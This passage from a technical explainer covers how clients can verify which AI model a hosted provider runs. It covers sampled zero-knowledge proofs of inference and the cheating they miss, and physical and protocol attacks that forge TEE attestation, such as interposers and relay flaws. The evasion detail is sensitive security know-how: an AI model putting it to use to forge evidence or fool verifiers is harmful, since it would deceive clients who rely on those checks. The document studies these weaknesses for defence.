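The hospital's client refuses the service, and the hobbyist's accepts it. The auditor tested the model with filter rules e310, but the provider has since replaced them with f552. The new rules may well be better, perhaps because they stop a recent jailbreak, but the hospital has no test result for them. Its client can look for a server that still uses e310, wait for the auditor to repeat the test, or ask a staff member to approve an exception.

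The hospital has to make this decision before it sends a letter. Nearly all the fields exist before the request is made, so the hospital's client can ask for them when it connects. The filter's result and the response hash come only with the answer, and the client can use them to decide whether the summary may enter the patient's record.

A month later, the provider replaces d902 with a newer model, b17c, and the auditor passes it with filter rules f552. The hospital's client now accepts the service because it allows any audited version, which suits the hospital because it wants improvements as long as someone has tested them. The hobbyist's client stops, because the game's prompts may no longer work with the new model.

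The hobbyist's rules are easy to apply but protect less than they seem to. The client ignores the hardware evidence, so the hobbyist would notice an update that the provider reported, but would not notice if the provider ran another model and kept reporting d902.

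## Proofs that need no trusted hardware: FlashProve-Next

The provider could show the hobbyist that weights d902 produced an answer by attaching a mathematical proof, which the client could check on an ordinary computer without trusting a chip maker.

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a small example. A program reads two secret numbers and publishes their sum. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and gets a proof that the program ran correctly and returned 5. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. With a hosted model, the weights correspond to the secret numbers and the model's answer corresponds to the published sum.

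To make such a proof, the provider writes the computation as a long list of equations and publishes a commitment that fixes every intermediate value. A random challenge then combines the equations into a few that the client can check quickly. If even one equation is false, the combination is almost certainly false too. The challenge comes from a hash of the provider's commitments, so the provider can't know it before committing. The provider mixes random numbers into the values to keep them secret.

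### Why a complete proof costs so much

For a language model, the list of equations is very long. *NanoZK* (2026), a proposal for proving models layer by layer, estimates that one pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, takes more than 100 million multiplications. Some other steps, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, cannot be written directly as equations and require lookup tables.

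On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main figures. One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a client can check it in 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads. The provider also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests.

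An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, the same number would take nine seconds. But *FlashProve-Next* reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times the GPU time that an ordinary server needs to process the prompt. A provider that proved every answer this way would use most of its GPUs for proofs.

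FlashProve also proves an integer copy of the model, not the model a provider normally runs. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while providers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. When two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider can therefore be unable to prove the answer it sent.

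Such a failure can also leak information, because it depends on hidden values inside the model. If one honest answer in a million failed, an attacker who sent a million requests would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer copy to customers, but FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than most conversations need. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it.

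### How FlashProve-Next works

Later that month, the independent researcher Liang Song published *FlashProve-Next*. Song's system lets the provider keep floating-point arithmetic and prove only a random sample of the computation.

1. The provider publishes `model_id`, a commitment to the weights, their number format, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed.
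2. The server answers requests as usual, while a recorder saves the inputs and outputs of each large operation.
3. After the answer, the provider commits to this record together with the request and the answer.
4. A hash of these commitments selects the pieces of computation to check.
5. The provider proves that the selected pieces are correct without revealing them. The client checks the proof against `model_id`.

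FlashProve-Next checks each matrix multiplication separately, using the recorded inputs, and allows only as much error as rounding can cause in that one operation. Checking larger pieces of the computation would require a much looser limit because the possible errors build up. In one test, Song simulated a provider that had rounded the weights to 8 bits. Every multiplication with the rounded weights failed its check, but checks of whole layers flagged only 3.3% of the work.

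Relying on recorded inputs created a loophole. Zero times any weight is zero, so a provider could skip a layer, record zeros and pass the check. In a test, this trick saved 38% of the computation, yet only 0.01% of the work counted as bad. Song therefore counts a piece of the work as bad if anything it depends on, up to three steps back, is bad.

"As usual" in step 2 needs qualifying. With a default setting of PyTorch, a common AI library, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows exceeded the permitted rounding error, so the provider has to choose more precise arithmetic. The more precise arithmetic slowed a small model by 1% to 3%, and recording slowed a larger one by a further 1% to 13%. The first version also doesn't cover requests where the client sets the temperature.

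### How many samples are enough

Suppose half the work behind an answer is bad. One random sample misses the bad half with probability 0.5, and k samples all miss it with probability 0.5ᵏ. The chance of missing it is one in 1,024 with ten samples and about one in a trillion with 40.

Forty would be plenty if the provider had only one try. But the hash that selects the sample also covers random numbers that the provider picks. A cheating provider can change them, look at the new sample, and repeat until the sample misses the bad work. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰:

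2⁶⁴ × 0.5ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰, so k ≥ 104.

Song reserves half of the permitted 2⁻⁴⁰ for other ways a false proof might pass. That leaves 2⁻⁴¹ for the sampling, which raises k to 105.

The system draws 315 samples, 105 from each of three pools: the computation for the input, the computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. If all the computation were in one pool, a provider could exploit long prompts. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, it could generate the whole answer with a cheaper model, and only about 5% of the computation would be wrong.

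To catch cheating that affects only a tenth of a pool, the client needs many more, because each sample now misses with probability 0.9:

0.9ᵏ ≤ 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so k ≥ 105 × ln 2 / (−ln 0.9) = 690.8.

| Share of bad work the proof must catch | Samples per pool | Samples in all | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

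The client can reduce these numbers by supplying the randomness. It saves the provider's commitment before revealing a random seed that selects the sample, so the provider can no longer search for a convenient sample on its own. Song allows for 2³⁰ attempts and a 2⁻²⁰ chance of success in this mode, which requires 51 samples per pool, or 153 in all.

### What ran from end to end

| Model | Samples | GPU time to prove | CPU time to check | What the proof covered |
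|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | 3,752 s | 12.0 s | A complete response |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | 450 s | 10.8 s | A complete response |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 160 s | 7.2 s | A complete response, with too few samples for the guarantee |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not applicable | 1.49 s | 0.02 s | One component, with public weights |

The two tests on the 0.6-billion-parameter model used different GPUs and different versions of the software, so the smaller number of samples accounts for only part of the speed-up. The checking time of about 10 milliseconds that the paper advertises was for a 64-row test circuit. Checking the 450-second proof took about a thousand times as long.

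The tests on larger models establish much less. With six samples, two per pool, a provider that got half of a pool's work wrong would pass one time in four. The 30-billion-parameter test revealed the weights it checked and didn't show that the computation produced the answer the server sent. The largest model with a complete proof at full strength therefore has 0.6 billion parameters.

On that model, Song also tried 13 attacks with 12 samples each, including weights rounded to 4 bits, skipped layers and an altered system prompt. The verifier rejected all 13 and accepted the honest response.

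Proofs are still slow, even with sampling. With preparation, the 153-sample proof took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the response on an otherwise idle GPU. On another GPU, the same model produced 24 times as many tokens per second when it handled 32 requests at once, so the proof's computing overhead would be far higher relative to a busy server. FlashProve proves a much larger model in far less time, but it doesn't cover floating-point arithmetic or hide the architecture.

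Song suggests having the provider commit to all responses and prove about 1% of them. If the auditor picks that 1% at random after the provider commits, a provider that substitutes a cheaper model in n responses goes undetected with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 substitutions and 0.004% for 1,000. The audits would eventually catch occasional substitution, which the outside tests of APIs often missed. But most clients would have no proof for their own answers.

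### Cheating that can still pass

FlashProve-Next guarantees nothing about cheating below its threshold. According to *FlashProve-Next*, at the default threshold of 50%, a provider can skip just under half the work in a pool, or replace just under half the tokens, in every response and still pass.

The sampling formula suggests that the gap is smaller in practice, though still serious. If 49% of a pool is bad, a provider would need about 2¹⁰² attempts to find 105 samples that all miss the bad part, which is infeasible. If 10% is bad, 105 samples all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰⁵, or about one in 64,000, and a server can easily make that many attempts. When the client supplies the seed, the provider can't keep redrawing, and a pool that is 10% bad passes a 51-sample check only about once in 216 tries.

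A change to a single token is more dangerous for the clinic. If the provider alters one number, such as a dose, in a 500-token summary, the 105 samples from the token pool all miss it with probability (499/500)¹⁰⁵, or 81%, even on the first attempt. FlashProve can check every token of a reply, and Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to its speed.

Checking more samples doesn't expose cheating when every piece is within the rounding limit. In a long text, a provider can ignore the words that least influence the answer and change the result by no more than rounding would. Song found that on Qwen3-4B with 32,768 tokens of context, an ideal cheater could save 33% to 37% of the computation this way, even after FlashProve-Next recorded an extra value to limit the problem.

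### Lighter schemes and whom the client has to trust

Other schemes need far less computation but require the client to trust someone, or the provider to publish its weights. In *TensorCommitments* (February 2026), Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues report that for LLaMA2 the provider's extra work takes 0.97% of the inference time and the client's check takes 0.12%. The provider commits to the outputs of the model's layers, and the client then asks for proofs about layers chosen for their influence on the answer.

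The commitment depends on a secret number. The provider treats the values as points on a polynomial f and commits to f at a secret point τ. Take f(x) = x² + 1 and τ = 5. To prove that f(3) = 10, the provider divides f(x) − 10 by x − 3, which gives exactly x + 3. The client checks the result at τ:

f(5) − 10 = 16 and (5 + 3) × (5 − 3) = 16.

For a false value, the division leaves a remainder, and a provider that doesn't know τ can't make the two sides of the equation match. The real scheme does this arithmetic in a disguised form, so neither the client nor the provider learns τ. Anyone who knew τ could falsely claim that f(3) = 12 and pass the check by supplying 7 as the quotient, because 26 − 12 = 7 × 2. The client therefore has to trust that whoever ran the setup didn't keep τ.

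The setup also gives the client the model's weights, which rules the scheme out for GPT or Claude. Because the client checks only some layers, the chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which layers it checks. Baser and colleagues also note that the commitment checks alone don't establish where the committed values came from.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) record the computation in hash trees, which need no secret number, and open entries along randomly chosen paths. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

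*Sable* (2026) proves every bit of the computation but doesn't hide everything it uses, so for a closed model, its proofs would leak the weights after about 20,000 requests. FlashProve-Next avoids this by keeping the opened parts of the weight commitment inside the proof, so a provider can issue any number of proofs.

| Method | Whom the client has to trust | Can the weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|
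| Remote attestation | The chip maker | Yes |
| FlashProve | No outside party | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | No outside party, for cheating above the threshold | Yes by design, but the proof of secrecy for the fastest version is unfinished |
| Sable | No outside party | No |
| TensorCommitments | Whoever ran the setup | No |

Even without an outside party, the client still relies on the cryptography and on the program that checks the proof. Anthropic's researchers proved FlashProve's protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and also used Lean to write a slow reference verifier. Help Net Security reports that the fast verifier, written in C++, gave the same result as the reference on every test proof, but that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code match exactly.

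### The layers a proof can reach

FlashProve-Next provides stronger evidence about model identity than a hash of the loaded files. Its proof covers the computation, so it can also expose a server that loads the right weights and then rounds them in memory. It also covers the hidden system prompt, which is one part of the safeguards, because the provider can't change that prompt without publishing a new `model_id`. The first version doesn't cover separate filters, though a provider could commit to each filter as a separate model.

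The test record can refer to the same `model_id`. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that proof of the running version would let an auditor or user check whether outsiders evaluated that version. Without outside evaluations, a provider could commit to a mediocre model from the start and give it an impressive name.

Proofs of inference show that the provider holds a correct record of the computation, wherever it took place. They don't cover the platform, most of the serving software or the organisational controls. The proofs can be valid even if the machine lacks security patches or lets one customer's data leak to another. The clinic operator's logging line, for example, wouldn't invalidate any of them.

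FlashProve-Next even gives the provider more data to protect. Apple's nodes delete a request once they have answered it, but a provider that uses FlashProve-Next has to keep the intermediate values until the proof is finished. Song's plan for reliable delivery also calls for several copies. An early version recorded 0.82 MB per token for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 1,000-token letter from the clinic would leave about 820 MB of intermediate values on the provider's machines, and the clinic would have no evidence of who could read them.

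## Attacks on the hardware and protocols behind attestation

The clinic still depends on evidence signed by a chip to know who can read its letter, because a proof of inference doesn't show this. Since September 2025, researchers have forged such evidence with equipment that a hobbyist could afford. Most of the attacks require opening the server, which the company behind a hosted model or the data centre it rents from can do at any time.

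### Four attacks on server memory

A running program keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor. TEEs encrypt this data, but on current server processors the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, and the processor can't detect whether the data it reads back is out of date. Someone with physical access to the machine can exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

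| Attack | Disclosed | Processors and memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestation evidence |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, and the power to corrupt or replay it |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and secret keys from a program on AMD |
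| DDRop | September 2026 | The same three, with DDR5 | $159 | False TDX evidence and control of protected virtual machines |

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the WireTap attack to get a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Intel's verification software accepted the evidence they forged with the key. Battering RAM requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the attack. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects all systems with DDR4 memory.

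TEE.fail matters more for hosted models because it works against Intel's TDX, which protects entire virtual machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted the attestation key from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They built the equipment for the attack from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. On AMD's processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, which is serious for that program but doesn't let anyone forge AMD's attestation evidence.

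They also attacked dstack, Phala's software kit for running programs in TDX. They passed NVIDIA's attestation with evidence from a GPU in another computer, while a language model application ran without protection. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPU reports did not identify the virtual machine that the GPU was serving. The format that Kostal and colleagues drafted requires the CPU and GPU evidence to belong together, but this helps little if the attacker can also forge the CPU evidence.

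In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) produced false evidence without stealing a key. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one. Intel's genuine software then signed the false value. TDX's stronger memory protection mode doesn't prevent this forgery. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes and do the rest through software.

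### Why hosted models are exposed

Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical interposers are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded similarly to DDRop. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel can't update the memory encryption of existing processors, so a real fix requires new chips.

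The chip makers' technical documents do exclude physical attacks, but customers can easily miss the exclusion. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA don't make it prominent, and that all three promote their TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical access is one of the main threats.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating three roles: running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data. A hosted model needs this separation because the client doesn't want to have to trust the provider. But whoever runs the chip can open the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might get access, including rogue technicians, people who tamper with parts in transit, and authorities with legal powers.

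A provider with its own data centres could attach an interposer without outside help. Cohere's staff would need help from someone at Microsoft, because Cohere's AMD machines are in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

If a server leaks the clinic's letter, one patient suffers. Someone who steals an attestation key can write false evidence for any software and any client. Suppose the clinic's operator has such a key on Tuesday, when the server is running the altered image that copies prompts:

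| Check | Tuesday, genuine evidence | Tuesday, forged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificate chain | valid | valid |
| Nonce sent / nonce returned | e27a / e27a | e27a / e27a |
| Connection key seen / key in evidence | b6d0 / b6d0 | b6d0 / b6d0 |
| Serving image, expected 7c3e | **1f86** | 7c3e |
| Weights, expected d902 | d902 | d902 |
| Outcome | the clinic sends nothing | the clinic sends the letter |

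The operator writes 7c3e into the report and signs it, which doesn't require a machine with a TEE. The clinic's program works correctly but can't detect the fraud. Every other assurance that relies on the same signature also fails, including Tinfoil's hash of the weights, AIR's receipts and the audit scores of Schnabl and colleagues.

IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes diversion attacks, in which an attacker who controls the network redirects a client to a compromised machine. The attack works with the attestation key of any machine in the world, so an outsider could buy a server, extract its key at home and pose as the clinic's provider.

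*TEE Anchor* explains that the chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to the identity number of one processor. The outsider would therefore fool a client that accepts any genuine Intel chip, but not one that accepts only the provider's listed chips.

### The protocol flaw reported in July 2026

A client can also receive genuine evidence from the wrong machine. The primary paper on this problem is *Intra-handshake.fail*, by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a 2026 IETF draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, sets out the findings and lists the affected products. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarises a report by The Register about the problem.

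The flaw concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. The two sides first carry out a "handshake" that produces a series of keys, the last of which encrypts the client's data. Some systems send attestation evidence during the handshake, before the last key exists, so the evidence can't refer to that key. These systems rely on the evidence describing the machine at the other end of the connection, but an attacker can pass on evidence from a sound server while the client encrypts its data for a different machine.

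The team used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. The team then tested its own improved version.

| What the evidence includes | Tied to the first shared secret | Tied to the handshake key | Tied to the data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonce, the server's public key, or both (four designs) | No | No | No |
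| A value that the handshake produces early, alone or with the others (three designs) | Yes | No | No |
| The team's improved version | Yes | Yes | No |

The clinic's evidence contains a nonce and a hash of the server's key, much like one of the four weakest designs. Cocos AI and Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems, both used that design. Sardar and colleagues also list Meta's private AI service, which used only a nonce.

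People disagree about the flaw's reach, though few dispute that it exists. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) argues that the researchers broke one way of building the connection, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but the argument fits the findings, since the attack relays genuine evidence.

*TEE Anchor* argues that if the evidence covers the server's certificate, a relay succeeds only when the attacker has the matching private key or an attestation key. It assumes that these keys leak only through physical attacks, because it treats bugs in the server's own software as a separate problem. Sardar and colleagues insist that the flaw matters even without physical access. A clinic whose provider runs a large, complicated inference server shouldn't assume that bugs never leak keys.

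The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and published hardware attacks on TEEs score lower, according to the draft. The comparison is a poor guide to the harm because WireTap and TEE.fail have no score, and Intel and AMD consider them out of scope.

Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the evidence can include a value derived from the finished connection's secrets. They believe only this approach can tie the evidence to the data key. Privasys, another affected developer, switched to it in September 2026. One vulnerable IETF draft had already been withdrawn by its authors in July. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) lists older versions of Contrast as vulnerable.

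Van Lare prefers to attest each machine first, give a secret only to those that pass, and build the connection from that secret. This works better for a company connecting its own machines than for a public API with millions of clients. TLSLatch, the system by Gu and colleagues, checks the evidence during the handshake and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. Its method is not among the seven the team tested. Apple and Cohere add a layer of encryption to each request, which also makes a diverted request unreadable.

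### Patches, revocation and lists of trusted chips

Patch levels in the evidence help most against attacks that an update can fix. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) describes one such attack, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious cloud host could read protected memory and forge AMD's attestation reports without physical access to the machine. AMD has issued firmware updates, so a client can refuse any machine without them. An unpatched machine should not be able to pass as a patched one, because the attestation key changes with each update. Cohere's proxy enforces a minimum patch level on AMD machines.

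But clients can't demand a patch for a flaw they don't know about. The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before the public learned of it. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack that forges AMD's reports. Patch levels don't help against TEE.fail, because the stolen keys came from fully patched machines.

Revocation has a similar weakness. A chip maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate, and clients that check for revocation will then refuse the key's signatures. But someone has to discover the theft first, and a thief who uses the key sparingly may never be noticed. *TEE Anchor* notes that the chip maker may also take time to act on a report, so it lets machine owners publish their own revocation lists. DDRop leaves no stolen key to revoke, so the owner would have to identify the compromised machine.

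Lists of trusted chips address the outsider who extracts a key at home. *TEE Anchor* compares several schemes.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that issues its own certificates | Intel, AMD and Arm |
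| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Any with a readable identity number |

TEE Anchor's check takes about 5 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to omit it. But the list is only as trustworthy as its owner. If a model provider both owns and certifies the servers, the client is again taking the provider's word. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has members witness machines in person and uses tamper-evident radio tags, which gives stronger evidence but costs more. Like Apple's ledger, these lists can't show whether someone tampered with a machine after it was listed.

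With a second, independent root of trust, which Apple requires for its most sensitive components, an attacker who stole one key would have to steal another. DigiCert's service for Google Cloud, which Help Net Security describes as a neutral root, would protect a client from a leaked Intel key only if DigiCert's check doesn't rely on Intel's evidence.

Inspections of data centres can find interposers, but they are unlikely to coincide with an attack. If an attacker needs 45 minutes to extract a key, as in WireTap, a surprise inspection once a year has about a one in 12,000 chance of happening during the attack. Afterwards, the attacker can remove the interposer and keep using the key. Continuous camera recording and access logging are therefore more useful than visits, provided someone other than the provider reviews the records.

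### Which adversaries attestation still constrains

| Adversary | What attestation prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Careless provider | Running the wrong build, weights or patch level unnoticed | Flaws in the approved software |
| Remote intruder | Replacing the measured software unnoticed | Exploiting the software while it runs |
| Administrator without physical access | Reading protected memory or hiding a changed image on a patched machine | New software attacks such as Mior |
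| Outsider with a stolen key | Posing as a provider whose clients check a list of chips | Deceiving clients that accept any genuine chip |
| Technician with brief access | Little without cameras, access logs or a second root | Extracting a key or installing an interposer |
| Provider that owns the data centre | Little if it is willing to forge evidence | False evidence for any layer the hardware signs |

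The first three adversaries probably account for most problems in a hosted service. Attestation can expose logging added by mistake, an old model left on a few servers and an overdue patch. In each case, the people involved aren't trying to forge anything.

Attestation makes cheating harder and riskier for a dishonest provider but doesn't rule it out. Without attestation, the provider can replace a model by editing a configuration file and later call the change a mistake. To forge attestation evidence, its staff have to tamper with a server or steal a key, which would be much harder to explain to a court.

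## Anthropic's confidential inference design and the obstacles for a frontier provider

A provider may want to deceive its clients about its own machines, but when its weights run on another company's machines, it needs reliable evidence about them. Anthropic serves Claude partly from rented servers, and anyone who can read those servers' memory could copy the model. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, published a design for this situation.

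### User data, weights and the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out two aims, which are to keep users' prompts and answers confidential and to do the same for the model's weights and architecture. A system can achieve either aim without the other. The paper also treats a client's ability to verify the software as optional. Without it, the system can still keep data confidential, but clients have to trust the model's owner. A provider could therefore use such a system to protect its weights without giving clients any evidence of what software it runs.

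The paper describes two ways to bring an accelerator, such as a GPU, inside the protected boundary. In the native approach, the chip isolates its own memory, encrypts the data it sends and signs its own evidence, as NVIDIA's H100 does. In the bridged approach, the chip lacks these features, and the system ensures that only the TEE on the CPU can reach it. Data then travels to the chip unencrypted, which leaves it open to some side-channel attacks.

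Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a bridged design that the company was working on:

1. A small program, the loader, starts in its own virtual machine, and a security chip (a TPM) signs its measurements.
2. A keyserver checks this evidence and gives the loader the decryption keys.
3. The rest of the inference server, which Anthropic treats as untrusted, passes encrypted requests to the loader.
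4. The loader decrypts each request, runs it on the accelerator and returns an encrypted answer.

The loader runs only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. Most of the inference server can change often without affecting the loader's security.

The design leaves two gaps for a client like the clinic. Anthropic relied on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor, because methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator weren't well established. A separate API server decrypts each prompt to turn it into tokens. Anthropic calls that server's security equally important but doesn't describe it. The operator's line of code that copies prompts would work there too, so the clinic would need evidence about both servers.

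### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

Anthropic called the design an early sketch. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported a working prototype that tests whether its production service computed an answer with the expected weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, and this signing has exposed one rare, harmless fault. These checks protect Anthropic against tampering inside its own systems, and clients don't receive the signatures.

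On 2 December 2026, Amazon and Anthropic announced that companies could run Claude in their own data centres, on machines that Amazon installs and manages. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reports that Amazon's new Nitro v7 technology, which is meant to keep all operators away from the chips, was one reason Anthropic agreed. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) adds that Amazon says it meets security requirements set by Anthropic. As these articles describe it, customers rely on Amazon's design and promises for assurance.

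OpenAI may be the first of the two to offer clients attestation. On 25 November 2026 it announced that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of companies, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). The service processes companies' requests in isolated hardware with verifiable access controls. OpenAI has given no date for a wider launch. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicted in December 2025, with about 70% confidence, that both companies would launch such services by mid-2027.

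### Weights that decrypt only on approved machines

Anthropic's keyserver is an example of attestation-gated key release, in which a machine has to present acceptable evidence before it can decrypt the weights. With the clinic's provider, it would work like this:

1. The provider encrypts weights d902. It can then store the files on any disk.
2. A server starts the serving image in a TEE and asks a key broker, a program the provider trusts, for the decryption key.
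3. The broker sends a nonce.
4. The server returns signed evidence that contains the nonce, its measurements and a public key it has just created.
5. The broker compares the measurements with the provider's policy. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the server's public key and sends it.
6. The server decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

When the operator restarted the server with image 1f86 on Tuesday, the broker would have withheld the key, and the altered server could not have loaded the model. This would have protected the clinic without requiring it to check anything. But the provider writes the policy, and if the provider had approved 1f86, the broker would have released the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) therefore calls for mutual attestation, in which the provider checks the machine before sending the key and the user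 checks the software before sending data.

The evidence also has to identify the right program. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a problem in the company's own system. The evidence covered a whole machine but not the containers (packaged programs) started on it later, so any container could have fetched another's keys. The company had to create a separate identity for each workload.

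In September 2026 OPAQUE, the company behind TRACE, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for the conditions under which weights may be decrypted. It is for model owners whose customers insist on running the model on their own infrastructure. The owner signs the conditions, the broker enforces them, and the owner can withdraw access later. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and workload in a single ordinary program with made-up evidence, and its 91 tests skip the GPU's cryptographic checks.

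The format doesn't show whether a signature came from the key's authorised holder or from someone who stole the key. This matters more in a customer's data centre, because the customer has the physical access that TEE.fail and DDRop required. Neither attack targeted Amazon's Nitro, so they don't show whether Claude is at risk there.

Key release still gives providers a commercial reason to build nearly everything a client would need: measured software, lists of approved values and a program that checks the software against those lists. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* includes key release in a standard design for running proprietary models on other companies' machines. In October 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced attestation services that can withhold keys in the same way. To serve clients too, a provider would have to publish its approved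 values and let clients request evidence.

### How much speed a TEE costs

Encryption and isolation slow programs down, which used to be a good reason for providers to avoid TEEs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) measured this slowdown on Intel CPUs and NVIDIA's H100. In 2026 NVIDIA tested a much larger model on its newer Blackwell Ultra GPUs. In this table, "in" and "out" are the tokens in the prompt and in the answer.

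| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU with SGX | Llama2, 1,024 in and 128 out | 4.8–6.2% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU with TDX | Llama2, 1,024 in and 128 out | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two Intel CPUs with TDX | Llama2 | 12.1–23.8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 GPU | Llama2, 7 billion parameters | 4–8% |
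| NVIDIA | HGX B300 with Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B at 8 bits, 1,024 in and 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 with Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B at 8 bits, 8,192 in and 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |

Two CPUs do worse than one partly because the hardware encrypts everything that passes between them. On the H100, Chrapek and colleagues found that the loss shrank as the server handled more requests at once. In NVIDIA's results for short prompts, the loss instead rose from 2.0% with four simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128, then fell to 4.6% with 256.

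NVIDIA sells the hardware, and the figure it advertises, up to 98% of normal performance, is close to its best result. It also used software tuned for the protected mode, and its results table omits the delay before the first token, even though it lists that delay among its measurements. But the independent H100 figures are similar, so the general size of the loss is credible.

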